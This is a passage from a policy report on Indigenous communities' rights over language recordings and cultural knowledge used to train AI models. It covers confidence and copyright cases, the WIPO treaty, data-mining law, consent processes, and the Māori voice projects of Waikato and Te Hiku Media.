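A model developer has normally never met the people who confided the knowledge, but that does not rule out a claim. In *Franklin v Giddins*, a man stole cuttings from a grower's new nectarine variety, then grew and sold the fruit himself. According to Doyles Arbitration Lawyers' *Franklin v Giddins*, the court held that he could owe a duty of confidence even though the grower had never told him anything. It ordered him to hand over the cuttings and barred him from using them or the new nectarines. A community could argue by analogy that a court should restrain the use of a model trained on stolen recordings, as well as order the return of the files. The analogy is imperfect because every cutting contained the whole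 genetic secret, whereas a model may retain very little of any one recording.

Pitjantjatjara people also tried to enforce Mountford's promise against others. A case note hosted by Concerned Historians, a human-rights network for historians, describes a 1982 action to stop an auctioneer and a later owner of Mountford's slides from showing or selling them. The claimants pleaded that Mountford had taken the pictures as confidential information for his personal use only.

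The result for a developer is likely to depend on how secret the material still is and what the developer knew. Courts usually treat information as no longer confidential once anyone can find it, so a claim over a story on hundreds of websites would probably fail. A claim is much stronger if the developer got past an archive's login, bought a leaked collection, or used files an archive had supplied for another purpose. A letter from the community would also help the claim, because a developer who has received one can hardly say it did not know.

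### Bulun Bulun and the artist's duty to the clan

John Bulun Bulun, a senior Ganalbingu man from Arnhem Land, painted *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole* in 1978. He had permission from senior members of his people, because the painting drew on their ritual knowledge. R & T Textiles later imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied substantial parts of the painting, and sold more than half. When he sued in 1996, the company admitted infringement, withdrew the fabric and agreed to permanent injunctions.

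That settled the artist's own claim, but George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu man, pursued another on behalf of the clan. He argued that the Ganalbingu people owned the copyright in equity, the body of law that governs trusts, and that Bulun Bulun held it for their benefit. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument. Bulun Bulun had sold the painting and kept the money, apparently without breaking any custom, which did not suggest that he meant to hold the copyright on trust.

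Von Doussa nevertheless held that the artist was a fiduciary, someone who must use a power in another's interests. The elders had let him use the ritual knowledge because they trusted him, and Ganalbingu law required him to protect it. He owed the clan a duty not to exploit the painting in ways that broke the clan's law and custom, and to take reasonable action against anyone who infringed the copyright. He had met that duty by suing, so the judge dismissed the clan's claim. If the artist had refused to act, the clan could have gone to court itself. In an extreme case, a court might have treated the artist as holding the copyright on trust for the clan.

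The judge used customary law as evidence of the relationship between artist and clan, but he did not hold that it bound outsiders. R & T Textiles took no part in the trial, so no opponent tested the clan's evidence, although a federal minister intervened on points of law. His comments about an artist who refuses to sue are less authoritative than the rest of the judgment because Bulun Bulun had not refused.

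A developer who scrapes a photograph of such a painting therefore owes the clan no fiduciary duty under this judgment. It might still face a copyright claim, brought by the artist at the clan's urging or by the clan itself, and could raise the usual defences. The judge's reasoning is more relevant when elders let a company record ritual knowledge for a stated purpose, because they too are relying on trust. But courts are reluctant to find fiduciary duties between commercial parties, and a written contract would protect the elders much better.

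According to evidence in the case, Bulun Bulun would probably not have needed to consult the other traditional owners before licensing the painting for an art book, but mass production of the kind R & T Textiles undertook required all of them to agree. A developer who relies on an old permission to publish should expect a community to see training as closer to mass-producing fabric than to printing an art book.

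### The WIPO treaty and the unfinished talks

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has worked on these gaps since 2000. Its member states adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge on 24 May 2024. According to WIPO, the treaty will require patent applicants to disclose where the genetic resources behind an invention came from. Genetic resources are biological materials of actual or potential value, such as a medicinal plant. If the invention draws on associated traditional knowledge, applicants will have to name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it.

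The treaty does not cover songs, stories, designs or languages as such, regulate training data, or give any community a right to refuse the use of its knowledge. It could affect a company that used a model to search records of traditional medicine for a new drug and then applied for a patent. Margo Bagley of Emory University said at an event in September 2026 that AI might speed up such discoveries but make it harder to trace the knowledge holders' contributions (WHO, 2026). An applicant who cannot tell where a model got an idea may be unable to name the community. The treaty lets applicants declare that they do not know the source, so poor provenance records could deprive a community of credit even when the applicant is honest.

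The treaty is not yet in force. It will take effect three months after 15 countries have ratified or acceded to it, according to the sustainable development institute IISD. Four countries (Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru) had done so by late July 2026, according to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists 38 signatories, but they do not include Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States or any member of the European Union. Even if the treaty were in force, it would therefore not apply to many of the largest AI developers in their home countries, although they would have to comply when seeking patents in member countries.

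Separate WIPO talks cover the broader subjects of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions such as stories, music and art. WIPO's *Report from the Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2026) sets out the committee's mandate for 2026 and 2027, which is to finalise one or more legal instruments without deciding in advance what kind. The committee has one more session, in March or April 2027. In July 2027, WIPO's General Assembly will decide whether to continue the negotiations or call a diplomatic conference, the usual last step before a treaty.

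Progress has been slow. After its March 2026 session, the committee carried its draft texts forward to the next one, according to WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026). Namboodiri (2026), in *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalked*, blamed developed countries for the delay. That report comes from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, but governments' own positions also show the disagreement. The European Union (2025) wants any instrument to be non-binding. The United States has proposed a questionnaire on existing national protections, and ABS Canada reports complaints that some states call for more evidence to delay the talks.

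The September 2026 session went somewhat better. Viviana Munoz Tellez wrote that negotiators had moved towards clearer objectives, in an article listed on the *Traditional Knowledge (TK)* page of the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Clearer objectives are still far from agreed rights, and a developer has no duties under a draft.

### Text and data mining in four legal systems

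Text and data mining means using software to look for patterns in large amounts of material. A developer who copies protected works to do this needs permission or a legal exception, and the exceptions differ sharply between countries.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright holders cannot opt out. Anyone else may mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including commercial training, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved the right, which they can do in machine-readable form for online material. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required providers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and to publish a summary of their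 training content.

The text and data mining exception may not cover everything a model retains. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. It held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies that the exception did not cover. On that reasoning, a model that could reproduce a copyrighted transcript would be harder to defend than one that had only learned a language's grammar from it.

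The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining and no statutory opt-out. Developers rely on fair use, which courts judge by the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, largely because the plaintiffs had not proved harm to their market, and suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs could often win. The emphasis on markets suits commercial publishers better than communities. A ceremonial recording that should never be sold has no market to lose, and harm to a community's customs has no obvious place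 among these four factors.

Australia has neither an American-style fair use defence nor a general exception for text and data mining, and its government ruled out adding a mining exception in October 2025. Its fair dealing rules are limited to purposes such as research, study, criticism and news reporting, which makes unlicensed commercial training risky. New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994 also allows fair dealing only for limited purposes and has no specific exception for commercial data mining. Both countries' statutes are stricter than American law, but the law that applies is generally that of the country where the copying happens. An Australian archive may have to rely on American law if a company copied its recordings and trained the model in California.

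In the European Union, an opt-out gives a community legal control only if the community holds the copyright or can persuade the holder to act. For the 1965 tape, the university could reserve its rights in the recording and the linguist's transcript, but the community could not. Once copyright has expired, nobody can validly reserve rights, because a developer no longer needs the exception. The archive can still ask developers not to crawl its site, and they can choose to comply, but this does not affect copies on other sites. A community could gain more by asking the university to transfer its copyright, so that the community could reserve the rights and sue in its own name until the copyright expired.

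### Wai 262 and the wait for national laws

New Zealand has the most detailed proposal for filling these gaps. In 1991 six Māori claimants brought a case known as Wai 262 to the Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates claims that the Crown has breached its 1840 treaty with Māori. They argued that the Crown had failed to protect Māori authority over their knowledge, creative works and native plants and animals. In its 2011 report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, the Tribunal agreed that the law gave too little protection to *kaitiaki*, the people responsible for looking after particular works and knowledge.

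The Tribunal proposed an expert commission with two main powers over creative works and knowledge. It would hear objections to offensive or derogatory public uses, and it would decide when commercial users had to consult the *kaitiaki* (guardians) of a work or body of knowledge, or get their consent. Works only loosely inspired by Māori culture have no identifiable guardians, so people could object to offensive uses of them but could not demand consent. The Tribunal also expected the commission to weigh guardians' interests against other people's. These limits would answer many of the open-access objections to a general property right. The scheme would not be easy to apply to a model, because guardians would first have to find out that a developer had used their material.

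The Tribunal's recommendations on these subjects do not bind the government, which had not created the commission by 2025. Parliament has acted on narrower questions. Under the Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014, anyone who publishes the haka "Ka Mate" commercially or communicates it to the public must credit the chief Te Rauparaha and the Ngāti Toa people, with exceptions for purposes such as education and news reporting. The Act does not let Ngāti Toa forbid a use. New Zealand's patent office can also seek advice from a Māori committee on inventions that appear to derive from traditional knowledge.

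Australia still had no stand-alone statute on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in July 2026. Janke and colleagues report that the government began a scoping study for one in 2022, and they expect legislation "within the next few years". Terri Janke chairs the government's expert working group on the planned law, so she knows the process well but also has a stake in its success. There is reason for caution about the timetable, because the government announced communal moral rights in 2003 and they never became law. The same white paper notes that Canada has legislated to implement the UN Declaration. That law places duties on the federal government and does not create a licensing scheme for AI companies.

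A few countries go further. Kenya passed a law in 2016 that protects traditional knowledge and cultural expressions without registration and requires prior informed consent for their use. Panama has had a law on Indigenous peoples' collective rights since 2000. A developer working in either country needs local legal advice, but neither law gives communities worldwide a right against a model trained in another country.

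| Force | Rule | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Copyright law where the copying takes place | Get the copyright holder's permission unless an exception applies |
| Legally binding | EU mining rules and AI Act | Respect valid opt-outs; for general-purpose models, also have a copyright policy and summarise the training content |
| Legally binding | Breach of confidence in Australia and other common-law countries | Avoid material that it knows, or should know, someone disclosed in breach of confidence |
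| Legally binding, but on the artist | The duty in *Bulun Bulun* | Nothing directly, but expect a possible copyright claim from the artist or clan |
| Legally binding | New Zealand's Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act | Give credit in the uses that the Act covers |
| Adopted, not in force | The 2024 WIPO treaty | Nothing yet; later, disclose sources in patent applications in member countries |
| Government policy | Australia's refusal of a mining exception and its plan for a stand-alone law | Follow existing copyright law and watch for a bill |
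| Proposed or under negotiation | The Wai 262 commission; WIPO's draft articles | Nothing unless governments adopt them |
| Only asked of companies | The UN Declaration, the CARE Principles and Traditional Knowledge Labels | Seek the community's consent and follow its conditions even where no law requires it |

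## Who can give consent for a community

A developer can ask for a community's agreement even where the law does not require it, but first needs to know who can give it. The copyright holder often cannot. In the example of the 1965 tape, the university could license most of the rights but had no authority to speak for the elder's people.

UN guidance on free, prior and informed consent mostly concerns land, large projects and legislation, though a study by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025) discusses consent in the context of data and the effects of AI. In July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (AIPP, 2026) still asked the Expert Mechanism for guidance specific to AI. It also called on companies to prevent the use and sale of Indigenous knowledge, languages and cultural expressions without collective consent, meaning permission that a community gives through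 its own process.

According to the United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023), there is still some debate about whether such consent is a right, a principle or a safeguard. If it is a right, a developer must accept a refusal, but if it is only a principle, a developer might think an honest attempt to get agreement is enough. A developer should promise at the start to accept a refusal, because people who cannot refuse are not being asked for consent.

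### Six steps for a developer

The first step is to identify the communities concerned, and the best place to start is the material itself. A recording's speaker, dialect, place and subject may each point to a different group. Brown and colleagues argue that Māori authority over data should operate at the appropriate scale, which might be an *iwi* (tribe), a *hapū* (a smaller group within an iwi) or another Māori collective. The United States has 575 federally recognised tribes, and the Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* points out that there could be as many approaches to AI. A consent file therefore has to name the specific communities, because "the Indigenous community" is never sufficient.

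The second step is to find each community's own decision process. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says a people should choose its representatives according to its own laws and customs, with attention to gender and other sectors of the community. Some communities have written consultation protocols, and a developer should ask for these before proposing a meeting. The Expert Mechanism also says representative institutions should have adequate resources without losing their independence. A developer could pay the community a fixed sum in advance, which it keeps whether or not it consents, and let it choose its own technical adviser.

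Next, the developer should disclose what it will copy, what kind of model it will train, who will sell or use the result, and whether the model could imitate a speaker's voice. It should also say which steps it cannot undo, such as releasing open weights.

The parties then agree on limits and benefits. Consultation, as the Expert Mechanism uses the term, allows a community to propose something different, so it might accept a speech recogniser for its own archive but refuse a synthetic voice. It might also exclude certain recordings, forbid transfer to another company, or require that the model run only on servers it controls. Benefits can include payment, jobs, copies of the recordings and ownership of the finished tool.

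The fifth step is to record who made the decision, by what process, on which version of the proposal and for which uses. The community keeps a copy, and the terms stay with the files when someone moves them. A refusal also belongs in the record, because otherwise the next project team may ask again as if nobody had answered.

Finally, the agreement needs conditions for renewal and withdrawal. It could sensibly require renewal on a fixed date, or when there is a new purpose, owner or kind of model. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) found in interviews with creative workers that people's decisions about consent change as the technology advances. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a contributor who felt informed when she agreed but later found that in some contexts she had no way to withdraw.

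A withdrawal clause should specify that the developer will stop collecting material, delete its files, leave the material out of the next training run and, if the agreement says so, take the model offline. Communities do make such demands. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which has strict rules against unauthorised data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete data that someone had improperly extracted from it.

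### What "informed" can mean for a general model

Pistilli and Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, doubt that anyone can give informed consent to generative AI in the usual sense. In *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), they argue that ordinary consent relies on a specific purpose, foreseeable results and a way to withdraw, and that generative models undermine all three. For example, an actor might agree to record audiobooks to train a voice model, which could then produce hate speech or a political endorsement in the actor's voice. The actor could not have assessed everything the model might say before agreeing to the training.

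This problem gets worse over time because models change as companies fine-tune them. A company that builds on someone else's model often has no access to the original training data, so it cannot go back to the contributors. Pistilli and Trevelin add that consent can reduce a person's later freedom because it allows others to create imitations that the person does not control.

Requiring people to foresee every use before they can give informed consent seems too strict, because nobody could then validly agree to the training of a general model, even a community that badly wanted its language in one. Medical biobanks face a similar problem, because donors cannot know what researchers will study in twenty years. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, in which donors agree to a process for approving studies rather than to each study. Donors learn what kinds of research the biobank allows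 and who will approve each study, and they can withdraw unused samples.

A community could do the same with a model, as long as somebody can still say no later. Saying no later is easier for some uses than for others.

| Planned use | What the developer can explain in advance | What consent can reasonably cover |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser for the community's own archive | The purpose, the users and how to switch it off | The system as described |
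| Commercial speech product | The first product and its market, but not later ones | The first product, with a new decision for each new purpose |
| General model that the company hosts | The kinds of use it allows or forbids, but not the answers it will give | Training under agreed limits, with a community body able to stop use in later versions |
| General model with open weights | The release terms, but not who will adapt the model or why | A permanent release, which the community should treat like a gift |

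A community may knowingly make such a gift. But a developer should not describe it as consent that people can withdraw, and should not ask for it when the material is restricted.

### Groups, members and minorities within minorities

All this assumes that a group can hold a right to decide. The political philosopher Peter Jones, in *Human Rights, Group Rights, and Peoples' Rights* (1999), distinguished two conceptions of such a right. On the collective conception, the members hold the right together, because their shared interest justifies a duty that no single member's interest could. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing.

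The difference matters if a council refuses a speech tool that most members want. On the collective conception, the refusal carries much less weight, because the right exists to serve the members' interests. On the corporate conception, the people as a whole, perhaps including its ancestors and descendants, can have a claim that does not depend on what today's majority wants. The Expert Mechanism's view that individuals cannot hold or exercise the right to consent fits the corporate conception well but is also compatible with the collective one.

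Chandran Kukathas rejected special group rights in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992). He saw cultural communities as associations of individuals, whose membership and boundaries change with politics. He argued that communities may run their own affairs, even illiberally, as long as members are free to leave. One objection is that a person who leaves can lose her family, home and language. Freedom to leave also doesn't help a dissenter who wants to record her grandmother's songs, because the songs belong to the community she would be leaving.

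In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka took a middle position. He defended "external protections", which shield a minority from the decisions of the larger society, but opposed most "internal restrictions", which limit the basic liberties of the minority's own members. A community's veto over a company's training run is an external protection. If a council uses the same veto to stop a member from contributing recordings of her own voice to a speech tool, it looks more like an internal restriction. Customary rules often do both. For example, a rule about who may tell a story protects the community from outsiders by restricting its own members.

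Leslie Green used the phrase "internal minorities" in 1994 for minorities within a minority group. They can be vulnerable because both the wider society and their own group can outvote them. Susan Moller Okin made the point about women in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), arguing that negotiations over group rights should fully include women, especially young women, because the leaders who speak for a group are often older men.

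Critics replied that Okin portrayed minority cultures as unusually oppressive, and colonial governments had used similar claims to justify interference. The underlying conflict reached the US Supreme Court in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). A mother sued because the Pueblo admitted as members the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. The Court ruled that federal courts could not hear the claim, which left the matter to the Pueblo. A technology company has far less standing than a federal court to correct a people's internal rules.

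A company can still refuse to profit from a decision that excluded some members of a community, and Indigenous organisations also want these members included. In a statement to the UN, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus (2025) called for the meaningful participation of women, young people, disabled people and LGBTQIA+ people within Indigenous communities. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2010) likewise noted that the right to participate applies to Indigenous peoples both collectively and individually. Women also hold authority of their own where custom reserves some knowledge for them, and a council of men has no authority to give that knowledge away.

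Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) proposes dividing authority between the group and the state by subject, so that neither controls everything. Applied to recordings, this suggests requiring the speaker's permission for her voice and her own words, and the community's permission for inherited knowledge. Each could give or refuse permission only for its own part.

Requiring two permissions will lead to more refusals, which will harm some community members more than others. Scoop's *Plans For Synthetic Reo Māori Voice To Empower Tāngata Whaikaha Māori* describes Geneva Hakaraia-Tino, a non-speaking Māori woman with cerebral palsy who has studied *te reo* (the Māori language). Her communication device could not pronounce it properly, which left out a large part of who she is. Nobody had refused her a synthetic voice in te reo, but if a community considers refusing one, people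 in her position should take part in the decision.

### Hard cases

When a speaker agrees and the community does not, whether a developer should use the recording depends on what it contains. A developer should not use an inherited ceremony with only one person's consent. The speaker has a much stronger claim over her own life story, and no council should be able to stop her from publishing it. The community's objection carries more weight when a company wants to train a model on that story, because she loses little if the company declines her recording, whereas the community may be unable to reverse its use. The case for training despite the objection is strongest when she needs the tool herself and the material is ordinary speech. If the speaker refuses, the community's approval does not entitle anyone to use her voice.

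Councils and elders can disagree because they have authority over different things. In British Columbia, most of the elected Wet'suwet'en councils signed agreements for a gas pipeline, while hereditary chiefs opposed it, and the dispute led to rail blockades across Canada in 2020. Canadian statute shaped the elected councils, whereas the chiefs' authority comes from Wet'suwet'en law. An AI developer who meets such a split should treat the community as undecided, even if one body has consented. It should pause and work only with material that neither side disputes. It can pay for further meetings if both sides want them, but should not run them.

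Several peoples may also share a language or story. In the late 1990s, researchers led by the University of Georgia began studying medicinal plants among the Maya of Chiapas, Mexico, and sought consent from individual communities. An organisation of traditional healers and midwives objected that the knowledge belonged to many more people than the researchers had asked, and the project ended in 2001. Yet if every group that shares knowledge has a veto, one group can stop the others from using their own language. A workable compromise is to let each people decide on its own recordings of ordinary speech, but to seek wider agreement where one people's story would reveal another's restricted knowledge.

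Many members live away from their community's territory, sometimes because a government moved them. They may need a language tool more than anyone at home, but a meeting in the village hall will not reach them. The developer should offer online sessions and ask the community's institutions how these members take part in decisions. But a willing speaker in a distant city does not represent the community just because she is easier to reach.

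When a speaker has died, nobody can ask her what she wants. Keegan told 1News' *What is real?* (2025) that there is a "clear possibility" of reviving a voice in future if enough recordings exist. Generating new sentences in a dead person's voice goes well beyond preserving what she said. If she recorded stories for her grandchildren, that is some evidence that she would have welcomed a searchable archive, but very little evidence that she would have wanted a synthetic copy of her voice. A developer should get the agreement of both her family and her community before making one, and should treat a lack of evidence about her wishes as a reason not to build it.

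Finally, some minorities have no officially recognised government. Recognition is a poor test of whether a people exists. North Carolina recognised the Lumbee in 1885, but they got full federal recognition only in December 2025. Other minorities, such as the Roma, live across many countries and have no single body that could give consent for all of them.

One possible substitute is the consent assembly, which *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes for personal data. Organisers would invite a random sample of the people affected and select members who reflect the population. The members would hear from the company and independent experts, deliberate, and then consent, refuse or consent with conditions. The researchers suggest passing on only recommendations with at least 75 per cent support, and convening new members when technology or regulation changes. Historically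 marginalised groups could hold a separate assembly and reach their own decision.

The proposal is a design exercise. In one of its imagined cases, an assembly refuses to let online platforms sell users' old photographs to a start-up that trains image models. A randomly chosen assembly would suit ordinary speech in a widely spoken minority language better than ceremonial knowledge, which custom may bar some of its members from hearing. There may also be no reliable list to sample from. A developer with a smaller budget could consult several independent associations, publish its plan in the minority's language and wait for objections, while keeping to low-risk material. The developer should describe this as consultation rather than collective consent.

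### A Māori voice and three iwi

Te Taka Keegan, a professor at New Zealand's University of Waikato and one of Brown's co-authors, supervised the master's student Kingsley Eng in building a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of te reo. Laurie Winkless described the result in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2026). Keegan objected that overseas companies had scraped Māori text and audio "with no input from us" and that Māori did not own the output.

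The plan for the University of Waikato student project *A new reo Māori AI Voice* named the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media as a partner. Te Hiku had already made a synthetic voice in a northern dialect, and the project was to find out what another iwi needed to make its own. The plan also included meetings with the speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, before recording. Katipa, a translator, educator and language mentor, agreed to lend her voice.

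Katipa first read passages from books, which produced four and a half hours of audio. She then read sentences and words, including very rare ones, from a list by Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguist. After cleaning, the team had 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings. Developers typically look for hundreds of hours, and the project plan had expected about 30.

The team compensated for the small amount of data by giving the model pronunciation rules. In te reo, vowel length can change a word's meaning. For example, *keke* means cake and *kēkē* means armpit. Eng trained the model on ordinary letters and on phonemes, which are symbols for sounds, and found that phonemes worked much better because the model had less to learn. Of the three open-source systems he tested, Piper gave the best results. It can also run offline, so the voice does not depend on an overseas company's servers.

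The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. For synthetic speech, researchers usually calculate this rate by transcribing the audio and counting the words that differ from the original text, so a low rate shows that the speech is intelligible but not that it sounds right to people from Waikato. To assess this, a professional evaluator of te reo judged the voice's naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness throughout development.

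The team also asked 68 fluent speakers to tell human clips from synthetic ones. They were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing if both kinds of clip were equally common. Even a few of Katipa's relatives, who knew her voice well, got it wrong. This is impressive for under eight hours of audio, but it makes control over the voice more important, because a stranger with the model could make Katipa appear to say almost anything.

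According to Keegan, the voice belongs to Katipa in ordinary intellectual property terms, but from a Māori standpoint it belongs to the collective. He described it as a treasure from her ancestors that she must protect for her grandchildren. So he began talks with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi she is affiliated with, instead of releasing the model publicly. "Guardianship of this needs to sit with them," he said, "rather than the university."

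In September 2025, the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reported that the voice was expected to be ready in a couple of months. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (2026) reported in February 2026 that it was nearing public release. The voice was ready for use in May, later than first expected, but the talks were still going on.

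Measured against the six steps, the project did well on the speaker's consent. Katipa knew what the team was building, and the team paid her fairly from a Google grant that came with no conditions or ownership stake. Keegan is from the region himself. The project's clearest weakness is the timing of collective consent, because the published accounts describe talks with the iwi only after the voice existed. Because the model is private, the iwi can still decide who uses the voice, or whether anyone does, but they can no longer decide whether to create it.

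Three iwi will share one voice, so they need a way to settle disagreements. Katipa also needs to know whether she can still withdraw. Catalyst IT has donated hosting and computing power for one year, after which someone must pay for them. The iwi could write their own licence terms or adopt terms like those of Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, which limits the use of Te Hiku's data to what benefits Māori.

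In *VoxHakka*, Chen, Lee and Chang (2024) scraped recordings from the web to build a text-to-speech system for six dialects of Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. They reported better pronunciation than existing public systems. Scraping solved their shortage of data, but unlike a recording session, it gives speakers no natural moment to agree or refuse.

### How consultation goes wrong

The most common shortcut is to rely on one convenient representative, such as an academic, an employee from the community or a national body that already works with companies. Tukaki (2026), in *#tereo*, reports that Google worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the national Māori language commission, to improve how Google Maps pronounces place names. The commission is a sensible partner for a national map, but it could not consent on behalf of Waikato or Maniapoto to a copy of their speaker's voice.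 It is a warning sign if the company chose the representative, if nobody can name the body that authorised them, or if one adviser has approved material from many peoples.

Seeking consent after the fact often looks like consultation because real meetings take place. The San peoples of southern Africa had long chewed the hoodia plant to suppress hunger. A South African research council patented its active compounds in the 1990s and licensed them to a British company without asking the San, who secured a share of royalties only in 2003. The expected drug never reached the market, and the San received little. In AI, the signs that consent is being sought after the fact are that the model already exists, the launch date is fixed, and the community is asked about wording or credit but never about whether to proceed. A company in this position should say that it is seeking a settlement for past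 use as well as permission for future use, and offer to stop using the material.

A developer may also treat consent to research as consent to a product, much as members of the Havasupai Tribe said researchers had treated consent to one study of their blood samples as consent to others. The dispute over Lakota recordings shows how bitter arguments about later use can become. In a dataset, the signs of this problem are a missing consent form, a form that mentions only research or education, vague permission to share data with "third parties", or a change of owner between the recording and the training run. If the people who signed would not have recognised the product as something they had agreed to, the developer has to ask again.

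## Recording new speech with a community

A community can set terms for new recordings before they are made, which is rarely possible with old tapes or scraped files. Developers need new recordings because speech recognisers learn best from audio paired with accurate transcripts, and most languages have very little of either. Someone has to find speakers, decide what they will say, check the results and choose who may use them.

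Three well-known projects made these choices differently. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, keeps its recordings and decides who gets access. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made volunteers' recordings available to everyone and now also offers communities stricter terms. Meta paid speakers of several hundred languages and released their recordings openly.

### Te Hiku Media and the ten-day campaign

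Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs collectively to five iwi in New Zealand's Far North. Its work on AI grew out of a decision about its archive. According to Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met at a local *marae* in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that led the station to move towards digital media. About 84 per cent of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North, so a local radio signal doesn't reach most of them.

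In *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, told Lee that the elders wanted community members to hear the stories online instead of leaving them on cassettes in boxes. Big global platforms require uploaders to sign over certain rights, so Te Hiku built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. Around 20 Māori radio stations now use the platform, and each controls its own content.

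Transcribing so much speech by hand was too slow, so Te Hiku decided to build a speech recogniser for te reo. The team first explained the project to elders, asked for their support and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. The elders' voices were the closest match to the archive, but the team needed far more speech, including from learners, children and middle-aged people.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, or about seven minutes a person. Peter-Lucas Jones, then Te Hiku's general manager, told Collins (2018), in *Whangārei Girls' High School and Te Hiku Media win*, that academics usually run such projects but that *haukāinga* (home people) led this one. Asking people to read set phrases limits what they can reveal,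 because nobody has to tell a story and each reader can see the exact words before agreeing to record them.

Lee reports that the resulting system transcribes te reo with 92 per cent accuracy and mixed Māori and English speech with 82 per cent. The article comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips and some of the software that Te Hiku uses, and Lee does not explain the test. But Te Hiku's own team reports a similar figure in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). The Māori model's word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent on a test set the team had built. Over the same period, the team moved to a newer model design and increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours.

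The same paper gives the best evidence of what a community gains by controlling a model's release. Many native speakers in the Far North pronounce the letters *wh* as *h*, so they say *whakarongo* (to listen) as "hakarongo", though everyone spells it the same way. Earlier versions of the model handled this correctly. A new version had a lower error rate overall but split such words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. Te Hiku's language specialists noticed this, and the team held that version back because it was worse at the speech of the people it was for.

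The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, because in English the sound *h* is nearly always spelled with the letter *h*. They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of the Kōrero Māori recordings, which contain a lot of regional variation, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between the two languages. A company that judged the model only by its error rate would probably have released the faulty version. Te Hiku's specialists also decide which recordings are suitable for training, and can withhold knowledge that is not open to everyone.

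### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku governs the recordings through its Kaitiakitanga licence. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* explains that Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the data, not the owner, and manages the data and any tools it builds from them according to *tikanga* (Māori custom). Any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku does not offer the data for open download and decides requests for access case by case.

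Te Hiku explains in the licence that it recognises the value of open-source technology, but that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from it. A company with a large data centre can do much more with 300 hours of free te reo recordings than a small Māori firm can, and could then sell the result back to Māori.

Te Hiku has written versions of the licence for its different products, and the strictest covers Papa Reo, an interface that lets other software use Te Hiku's language tools. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), users must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the interface for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori corpora (collections of language data), or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its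 online transcription service, also forbids using the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a company could run years of Māori broadcasts through the service and get a labelled training set for a rival product.

People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain their guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its tools. Rongo, a pronunciation app, processes a learner's recordings on the phone, and Te Hiku receives nothing unless the learner chooses to share. If she does, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recording and of the app's scores for it. It promises to use them only in line with tikanga and only to revitalise, preserve and promote the language. The licence does not set out how she could later withdraw a shared recording.

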